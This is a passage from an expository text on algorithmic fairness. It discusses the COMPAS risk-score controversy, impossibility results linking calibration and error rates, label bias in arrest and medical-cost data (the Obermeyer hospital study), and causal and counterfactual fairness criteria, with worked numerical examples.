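The false positive rate divides these false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that a score has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.65 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%. In the first group, it correctly flags 325 of the 500 people with the outcome. A precision of 0.6 then means that it wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, it correctly flags 260 of 400 people and wrongly flags about 173 of 600, a rate of 29%. If precision and recall are equal across the groups, the false positive rates will differ unless the base rates are also equal or the score makes no false flags.

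In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once precision was about equal. According to Chouldechova, giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better to let precision differ somewhat, for example by using a higher cut-off for one group.

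The identity also helps to assess the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the journalists had dropped people they could not follow for two years, unless those people had been rearrested. This raised the apparent rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who were not rearrested. But if the error rates for all defendants stay the same and the base rate is 36.2%, the identity implies a precision of about 52%, not the 61% that ProPublica reported. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding in place, but makes a COMPAS flag less reliable than ProPublica reported.

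Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group separately.
- Among people who have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
- Among people who do not have it, the average score is also the same in both groups.

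They showed that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. When a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in each group. With base rates of 50% and 40%,

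0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4.

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so everyone with the outcome must have a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same conflict.

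How much the conflict matters depends on what a court does with a flag. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. If the flag adds 12 months, then among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants serve on average 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6, months more than white defendants. If a flag instead leads to help with housing or drug treatment, the extra false positives may do little harm. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) similarly argues that reformers should look for ways to use algorithms that avoid the dilemma, instead of picking one definition of fairness or trading several against one another.

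### The case for calibration and a single threshold

Another response is to deny that fairness requires all of these measures. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven of them on an invented case in which nobody is treated unfairly. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

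Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 60% and 10 with coins labelled 40%. If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the program does much better in room A:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
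| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes |

The program isn't unfair to the people in room B, whose coins are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the usual statistical measures is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. If a score of 60% meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for another, anyone who took it at face value would treat people differently because of their race. The example counts equally against ProPublica's measures, Northpointe's appeal to AUC and precision, and the idea that fairness requires equal accuracy.

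Hedden limits his conclusion because race affects people's lives and what ends up in their records, whereas a room has no influence on how a coin lands. Unequal error rates may therefore still be evidence of unfairness, even if they do not amount to it. He also does not think calibration is enough for fairness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a reply in which critics accept the coin example but argue that several of the measures he rejects may be necessary for fairness in some widely used systems. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues instead that even calibration is unnecessary, because we do not think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration.

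*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) offers probably the best positive defence of scores like COMPAS. It proposes estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. If detaining someone has cost *c* and preventing a crime has benefit *b*, then detaining a person with risk *r* is worthwhile when *r* ≥ *c*/*b*. For example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their race.

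An invented example shows why they are not troubled by unequal false positive rates. In two groups of 1,000 people, everyone has either a 60% or a 20% risk, and the court detains those above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (detained) | 500 | 250 |
| People with a 20% risk (released) | 500 | 750 |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 100/700 = 14% |

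Everybody faces the same standard here, yet the false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A as in group B. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the court would have to detain about 167 low-risk people from group B, which would help nobody in group A. The alternative is to release high-risk people from group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most people who commit violent crimes know their victims, so the extra crimes would mostly harm group A's community.

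Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that the rule that best protects the public while equalising false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each race. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Many people would call that unfair too. But the case for a single threshold assumes that detention harms everyone about equally, so Corbett-Davies and Goel treat a single threshold as a starting point. The case also assumes that the score is a good estimate of each person's risk, which calibration cannot guarantee.

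### What calibration leaves open

COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but not by sex. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, and women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who used the same cut-off for both would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men they released. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the score should take sex into account, as risk assessments in Wisconsin do with the approval of the state's supreme court. This is also a problem for step 2, because leaving out sex, a protected attribute, made the score more misleading for women.

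Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, turns this into a general objection. Defenders of calibration say it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, but each person belongs to many groups. Suppose a score of 7 corresponds to a 55% risk among Black defendants as a whole, a 45% risk among women and a 30% risk among people over 50. A judge who knows that the score is calibrated by race still does not know what risk to assign to a 52-year-old Black woman who scores 7. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Developers cannot solve it by calibrating the score for every possible group, because if a score makes any mistakes, the people it is wrong about form a group for which it is not calibrated.

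A defender could answer that only some groups matter, such as those with a history of mistreatment. This is reasonable, but choosing the groups requires a moral argument, which an accuracy score does not supply. The choice of groups also affects what an audit finds. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a statistical method that searches for subgroups in which precision is unusually high or low. Applied to the Broward data, it flagged some subgroups of white defendants, although precision had been about equal in comparisons of whole races.

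A designer can also produce a calibrated score by ignoring information that distinguishes people. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Suppose that half the borrowers in one neighbourhood have good credit records and a 5% risk of default, while the other half have a 35% risk, so that 20% default overall. A bank that looks only at the address gives all of them a score of 20%. If minority and majority borrowers within the neighbourhood default equally often, this score is calibrated for both groups. But if the bank lends only to people with scores below 10%, it will turn away every reliable borrower there. A bank could do this on purpose or because it didn't think to collect credit records.

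Another reason calibration is weak evidence of fairness is that a score can be calibrated without anyone trying to make it fair. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that in many settings ordinary training produces a score that is calibrated within groups. As the score gets closer to the best possible one, it also violates the error-rate conditions more strongly. A company that reports calibration may therefore be showing little more than that it trained its model competently.

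None of these measures shows why base rates differ. A gap between 51% and 39% could reflect differences in age, poverty or past treatment by the courts, and the score would be equally well calibrated in each case. Causal definitions of fairness are meant to account for these reasons. The gap could also reflect how the police work, in which case part of it would be an error in the data.

### Arrest as a biased label

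Northpointe, ProPublica and most of their critics measured reoffending by arrests, but many people who commit crimes are never caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of ProPublica's false positives may therefore be people who did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the difference in arrests between the groups will not match the difference in reoffending. A comparison of errors by race can then be as misleading as a comparison of precision.

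Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each behave identically. In each group, 500 people have no job, and 60% of them reoffend. The other 500 have a job, and 20% of them reoffend. The police patrol group A's neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 75% of its reoffenders but only 50% of group B's. A developer trains a model on the arrest records, with neighbourhood and employment as its inputs.

| | Reoffend | Arrested | Model's score |
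|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no job | 300 of 500 | 225 | 45% |
| Group A, job | 100 of 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Group B, no job | 300 of 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Group B, job | 100 of 500 | 50 | 10% |

If the court detains everyone with a score of at least 40%, it will jail half of group A and nobody from group B, although people in the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. The usual tests would not reveal the problem because the held-out cases come from the same arrest records. On those cases, the model is perfectly calibrated within each group, and its AUC is 0.68 in group A and 0.66 in group B.

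The test would even penalise a model that predicted the true risks correctly. It would give people without jobs a score of 60% in both groups. Since only 45% of them in group A and 30% in group B have recorded arrests, an auditor would conclude that the model exaggerates everyone's risk and is especially unfair to group B.

Comparing false positive rates would at least alert an auditor to a possible problem, because 39% of the people in group A without a new arrest were flagged, compared with nobody in group B. But the rates were also unequal in the earlier example with a single threshold, where the groups really did differ in risk. To tell whether the groups before a court really differ in risk, the auditor also has to find out how the police decide whom to watch and arrest.

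Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem, which they call label bias, and say it has no easy solution. They suggest predicting only arrests for violent crime, because researchers believe these depend less on police discretion. This probably helps, but the gap in errors remains. For COMPAS's separate violent crime score, ProPublica found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Violent crime is also rarer, so only about 20% of the people flagged were arrested for it within two years.

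Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that biased arrest data undermine the usual defence of COMPAS. They say there is no good evidence that Black people commit crimes at a much higher rate, because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. This is a reason to distrust the recorded base rates, but it does not show that the true rates are equal.

In their reanalysis of the Broward data, they tried to isolate the effect of race on the score by comparing Black defendants with others who had similar recorded characteristics, such as criminal history. They used three methods that match or reweight people to make the groups comparable, and found that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher. They call this effect causal, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so any effect has to come through something else, and Northpointe told ProPublica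 that its formula includes education and employment. If those differ between people whose other records look alike, they could account for some or all of the gap. That would not settle whether it is fair to count them against a defendant.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that machine learning can enlarge a disparity already in the data. In the original scores, Black defendants were 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. The researchers trained a standard logistic regression on the data, and in its predictions the figure rose to 2.7. They used this model as a stand-in because COMPAS's formula is secret, so the result does not show that COMPAS does the same. Part of the increase may come from requiring a yes-or-no answer. For example, if 60% of people in one area and 40% in another have the outcome, and a model knows only the area, its most accurate prediction is "yes" for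 everyone in the first and "no" for everyone in the second.

Finally, they adjusted the model until it rated Black and other defendants high risk at nearly the same rate. Its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by less than 5% for other defendants. Critics of such adjustments would say that they achieve fairness at the expense of more crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the model became less accurate at predicting arrests, while the public cares about crimes. They are right that accuracy at predicting arrests can differ from accuracy at predicting crimes. But they have not shown that the adjusted model predicts crimes any better, because every measure of reoffending in the Broward records depends on the police.

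## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Nobody could check COMPAS against what defendants had actually done, but hospitals keep records of how ill their patients are. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to show that a score can predict its label about equally well for Black and white patients and still lead to very different treatment for them.

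American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

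The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The software's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The score was well calibrated for both races as a forecast of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, costs were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

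The researchers then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not raise the share this much, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a forecast can only estimate.

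### Why an accurate cost forecast understates need

Cost is an imperfect proxy for need because, although sicker people usually cost more, spending also depends on whether they get care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

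Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even with insurance, a poor patient may have no transport to a clinic or be unable to leave work or children. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Average spending gives no hint of the problem. Black patients cost 12% more than white patients overall, but they had 58% more chronic conditions.

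A simplified example shows how the error arises. Suppose a hospital spends $3,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $2,400 on Black patients, and offers a place to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. If the predictions are perfect, a white patient with four conditions qualifies, but a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $9,600 and would need a fifth condition to qualify.

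A cruder model might use only the number of conditions each patient has. If the two groups are the same size and equally ill, it will predict the average cost of $2,700 per condition for everyone. Its forecast is wrong for every patient, but it gives equally sick people the same score, and patients in both groups qualify with five conditions. In this example, the more accurate model is less fair. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

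Black patients had received too little treatment, so their costs understated how much care they needed, much as the pneumonia records understated the danger to patients with asthma because those patients had received intensive treatment.

### Retraining the model on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own, all using the same method and leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest.

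| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. This group accounted for a smaller share of total costs than the group selected by predicted cost, but almost the same share of avoidable costs.

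The researchers also took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

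The study did not name the company, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. State officials wrote to UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not". In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". It called their conclusions misleading, arguing that hospitals should use the score as only one of many pieces of information.

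Doctors at the hospital had other information, but it made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

### Why leaving out race did not make the score fair

A score that ignores race can still reflect racial prejudice, contrary to what a defender of step 2 might expect, because other inputs can carry the same information. In the simplified example, last year's bills would be $12,000 for a white patient with four conditions and $9,600 for a Black patient with the same four. A model could learn to give the Black patient a lower score without any data on race. The real score was already calibrated for cost within each race, so adding race would hardly have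 improved its cost forecasts.

Deleting more inputs would not fully solve the problem, because many of them reflect access to care. For emergency departments, *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) lists 32 possible proxies, including insurance type and whether the patient arrived by ambulance.

The label determines how a model uses such information. A model trained on cost predicts lower costs for people with poor access to care, and so ranks them lower. When the researchers trained a model on illness instead, the patients it selected changed greatly, even though race was still not an input. With a suitable label, including race may even help. Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes advice from Obermeyer and others that developers "focus on the target variable the algorithm is predicting"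 rather than on the inputs.

But when the label is wrong, the choice of inputs also matters. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained two models to predict cost, using records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 available variables. The other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic variables such as race. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many patients the programme enrolled. It also selected more Black patients.

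They also proved a general result. Let *Y* be the true need, *Y*′ the recorded cost, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* a possible extra input. If

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)

have opposite signs, then adding *Z* to a model of cost makes its predictions of need worse, at least when the model's forecast is a linear function of *Z*. Suppose that two patients have the same recorded diagnoses, but one lives next door to a clinic and the other lives far away. The first will probably cost more next year. The second sees doctors less often, so more of that patient's illnesses may be undiagnosed, and that patient may be the sicker of the two. Living near a clinic then predicts higher cost but lower need.

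The proof assumes the model has learned the average cost for every combination of inputs, so a larger dataset would not solve the problem. If cost differed from need only by random noise, extra inputs would not do this harm. But someone who has only cost data cannot calculate the covariance with need, and must judge its sign from what they know about how illness and spending are related. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that one "cannot entirely divorce the predictive enterprise from theoretical considerations".

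### How the error came to light

The usual tests would not have exposed the error, because they also used cost as the outcome. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues started from what the programme was for, which was to help people with complex health needs, and checked the score against illness. They asked whether

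E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white],

where *H* is a measure of health and *R* is the score. This takes little mathematics, but it requires health records as well as scores, and companies rarely give outsiders enough access to make the comparison.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a more general test of whether a model predicts the wrong thing. An auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes and a forbidden outcome that the model should not be predicting, calibrates the model's predictions separately for each outcome, and compares the errors. The model passes only if there is good evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. Failing does not prove that a model is invalid. In an admissions example, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. An auditor could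 have tested the hospital score with high cost as the forbidden outcome and chronic illness as the acceptable one, but would first have had to suspect that cost was the wrong target.

Even checking against health can miss the error if the auditor looks only at averages. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the synthetic records to convert the cost score into a forecast of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The forecast averaged 1.35 conditions per patient, and the actual average was 1.36. But for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the records, it predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient. It predicted too many for healthier patients, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

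About half of the Black patients' records fell into the under-predicted group, compared with a third of the white patients'. Within that group, the forecast also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. A model trained directly on chronic conditions had no detectable error in any of the groups that Modenesi and colleagues tested, although a small overall gap between the races remained. They also trained their own cost model, which overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a difference that an audit of race alone would have missed. These figures describe the synthetic records and may differ for the original patients.

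### The reply that a better label is still prediction

A defender of the theory-free argument could see the case as a success for prediction. In a joint experiment, the researchers and the manufacturer removed most of the gap by training another model on a better label, using the same inputs and procedure. They did not have to explain how diabetes develops or draw a causal diagram. Obermeyer and colleagues are optimistic, writing that "label biases are fixable".

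This is a good reason for hospitals not to abandon such models, but it does not show that theory was unnecessary. Each of the three retrained models in the table predicts its own label better than the other two do, so accuracy cannot determine which label to use.

The researchers had other reasons for preferring health. Evidence showed that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. The researchers also knew that spending depends on access as well as illness. In Kusner and Loftus's causal account, *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), racism had impeded Black patients' access to treatment, which lowered their costs without making them healthier. If access is missing from the data, a modeller has to state how access might affect costs and how ethnicity might affect access.

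*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, tests a statistical measure that might help choose the label. The measure, AEquity, compares how learnable the data are for different groups. Among high-risk patients, it differed between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not detectably when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed by race for every label. A warning like this before training would be useful, but somebody must still propose the labels to compare, and a difference between groups does not show which label is closer to need.

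The health label may also understate need, because a count of chronic conditions from hospital records misses illness in people who seldom see a doctor. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the same problem with diabetes diagnoses in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). They found that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even when race was one of its inputs.

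For some purposes, cost is the right thing to predict. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays private plans according to how much it expects their members to cost. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) puts annual spending on these plans at more than $450 billion. But if past spending on minority patients was too low, payments that match it may help keep it low. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* therefore evaluates two ways to make payments for minority groups match a target for fair spending. Setting that target requires a judgement about how much Medicare ought to spend, which past costs alone cannot provide.

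The hospital wants to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, which is a causal question that even a perfect forecast of illness would not answer. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid this question by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. That may often be true, but a nurse might do more for someone with poorly controlled diabetes than for a sicker patient whose disease no longer responds to treatment. The hospital could run a randomised trial to find out which patients benefit most.

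## Counterfactual fairness and what a causal test requires

Black patients' medical costs misled the hospital because they partly reflected poor access to care. A test score or an arrest record can have the same defect, since a person's race or sex may have affected it before anyone trains a model on it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a fairness test that tries to take this history into account. Under this test, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different race or sex. The comparison is with an imagined version of the person whose schooling, test scores and anything else that depends on race or sex have changed accordingly.

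With *A* for the protected attribute, *X* for the person's other features and *Ŷ*(*a*) for the prediction the person would get if the attribute were *a*, the requirement is

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other value *a*′ of the attribute. The real features and the real attribute appear after the bar on both sides because they are the evidence about who the person is.

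An invented example based on law school admissions shows how to calculate the imagined prediction. Applicants from group A average 160 on the entrance exam and applicants from group B average 150, and the causal model blames the whole gap on worse schooling for group B. It assumes that

score = 160 − 10*B* + *U*,

where *B* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and *U* is a hidden factor that covers everything else, such as ability and effort. One applicant from group B has scored 156.

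1. Infer the hidden factor. Since 156 = 160 − 10 + *U*, her *U* is 6.
2. Change the attribute. Move her to group A and keep *U* at 6.
3. Recompute whatever depends on the attribute. Her score would have been 166.

If the school predicts first-year grades as 0.05 × score − 5, it predicts 2.8 for her but would have predicted 3.3 had she been in group A, so the formula is unfair to her. The formula 3 + 0.05*U*, which uses only the hidden factor *U*, gives her 3.3 in either group.

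To work out *U*, the school has to know which group she belongs to. This is a problem for step 2 of the theory-free argument, because deleting the protected attribute would make the fair formula impossible to use. Kusner and colleagues give another example, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest version, the taste for red cars is *X* = *A* + *U* and the accident rate is *Y* = *U*, where *A* is race and *U* is aggressiveness. If *A* and *U* vary equally, the best straight-line forecast from car colour alone is *X*/2 plus a constant, and an insurer using it would charge drivers of that race half a unit too much. An insurer that also knows race can calculate *X* − *A* = *U*, which is fairer and more accurate.

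When a protected attribute affects the outcome as well as the inputs, a more accurate model can be less fair. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from the records of 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. Their two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have ranked them last. But the researchers believed that race and sex had biased the grades as well as the exam scores. If so, a model that predicts the grades more closely also reproduces more of the bias. As with arrests, equal error rates and calibration cannot rule out such bias in the outcome data.

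The researchers compared the two models' fairness by assuming that one of their own causal diagrams was true, so the experiment could not show that the models were really fair.

### Choosing which routes of influence to forbid

Counterfactual fairness forbids every route by which race or sex could affect a prediction, but people often consider some routes legitimate. Path-based versions of the test let a developer allow some routes and forbid others. In the Berkeley admissions case, sex might have affected decisions directly, through prejudice, or indirectly, through women's choice of departments.

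Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, show how to correct a decision for either route when the effects simply add up. Suppose that a college admits anyone with a rating of at least 62, and that

rating = 60 + *Q* − 5*F* − 3*D*,

where *Q* measures qualifications, *F* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *D* measures how competitive the department is. Women choose departments that are on average 2 points more competitive, and the model treats this as an effect of sex. A woman with *Q* = 20 applies to a department with *D* = 7.

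| Routes the college forbids | Correction | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54 | Reject |
| Direct effect of sex | Remove the 5-point penalty | 59 | Reject |
| Direct effect and choice of department | Also reduce *D* from 7 to 5 | 65 | Admit |

The equations and the applicant are the same in every row, so the decisions differ only because of a moral judgement about the routes. Kusner and colleagues would allow the route through departments if women chose them freely. Chiappa and Isaac reply that the route could be unfair from society's point of view if other people had discouraged women from applying elsewhere. It would also be unfair if the college had cut places in certain departments because women preferred them. A college with affirmative action might allow the direct route and forbid an indirect one, by letting its committee consider race while correcting for culturally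 biased tests.

Even people who agree on the routes may disagree about what the imagined person would be like. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML ...* quotes an example from the philosopher Lily Hu. Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7, applies for a job and gets no reply. To decide whether this was fair, one could compare him with Greg, a white student with the same average at the same school. But if Black students there get lower grades because of unfair obstacles, the right comparison might be a Greg with 3.9. Or it might be a Greg with 3.82 at a nearby school with more white students, since Jamal's race may have influenced where he went to school. The employer's treatment of Jamal could be fair by one of these comparisons and unfair by another.

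### What happens if the causal diagram is wrong

Data can never fully confirm a claim about what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups pass an exam, and an ideal experiment that changed people's group would leave the pass rate at half. Group membership might make no difference to anyone, or it might reverse every result, so that everyone who passed would have failed in the other group and vice versa. No experiment could distinguish these cases, because nobody can take the exam as a member of both groups. Kusner and colleagues use the possibility of such reversals to argue that a fairness test should not look only at average effects. They also concede that the assumptions needed to rule out such reversals are in general unfalsifiable, and that people should treat a causal model as provisional.

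Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how much fairness suffers when a causal model leaves out a hidden factor. They built a fair predictor for the law students, assuming that nothing besides race influenced both college grades and exam scores. Then they supposed that a hidden factor also influenced both, and calculated how far the predictions would change if a student's race changed. Unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation produced by the hidden factor moved away from zero, but increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar pattern.

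The early jump means that a small omission can invalidate a finding of perfect fairness, although Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that another slight error in their model caused some of the jump. They also report that their predictor stayed fairer than two ordinary ones, even with strong hidden confounding. But they scored the fair predictor by how much its output changed with race, and the ordinary predictors by how far their output differed from the fair predictor's. This weakens the comparison, because an ordinary predictor could count as unfair just for disagreeing with a mistaken model.

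A more basic problem arises when the people in the data are a selected group. The law school example used an applicant's distance from her group's average to measure her ability and effort. That is correct only if the applicants in both groups would have been alike with equal schooling. If poor schools had discouraged most of group B from applying, those who still applied would probably be unusually able. An average applicant from group B might then have scored 170 in group A, but the model would estimate 160.

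Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that almost all the models they found in this literature rely on an assumption of this kind, which normally holds only in a randomised trial. They describe a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Someone who reaches the application stage despite this is probably exceptional, but the usual calculation would treat a typical applicant with the disability as equivalent to a typical applicant without it. They argue that when the assumption fails, passing the causal test may guarantee only that a predictor's outputs have the same distribution in each group, which anyone can check without a causal diagram.

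Fawkes and colleagues also found a dataset that contradicts the assumption. The dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, contains American census records from 1994 for everyone who worked and earned more than a small minimum. Women were less than half as likely as men to meet these conditions. For the assumption to hold, a woman who was certain to be included would have had to be more than twice as likely to be included if she had been a man, which would mean a probability above 100%. Fawkes and colleagues could refute the assumption because the causal models made it precise.

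Ordinary fairness measures are open to similar mistakes, even though they don't require a causal diagram. In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues examined standard datasets for three faults: a poor proxy for the outcome, a selected sample, and other policies of the organisation that affect the outcome. A bank, for example, may charge some borrowers higher interest and so make them more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one fault, and about 60% had all three. Realistic amounts of error could make a fairness measure almost uninformative. Comparing the share of people flagged in each group was the most robust method, and measures based on precision were the most fragile. A developer who reports equal precision to avoid causal assumptions is therefore still making assumptions about how the data arose.

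### Whether anyone could change only a person's race or sex

Some critics think that no causal diagram with an arrow leading from "sex" or "race" could be right. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to these diagrams' modularity, which means that one can change one causal link without changing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, for example, stopping sex from influencing the choice of department would leave its direct effect on admissions unchanged.

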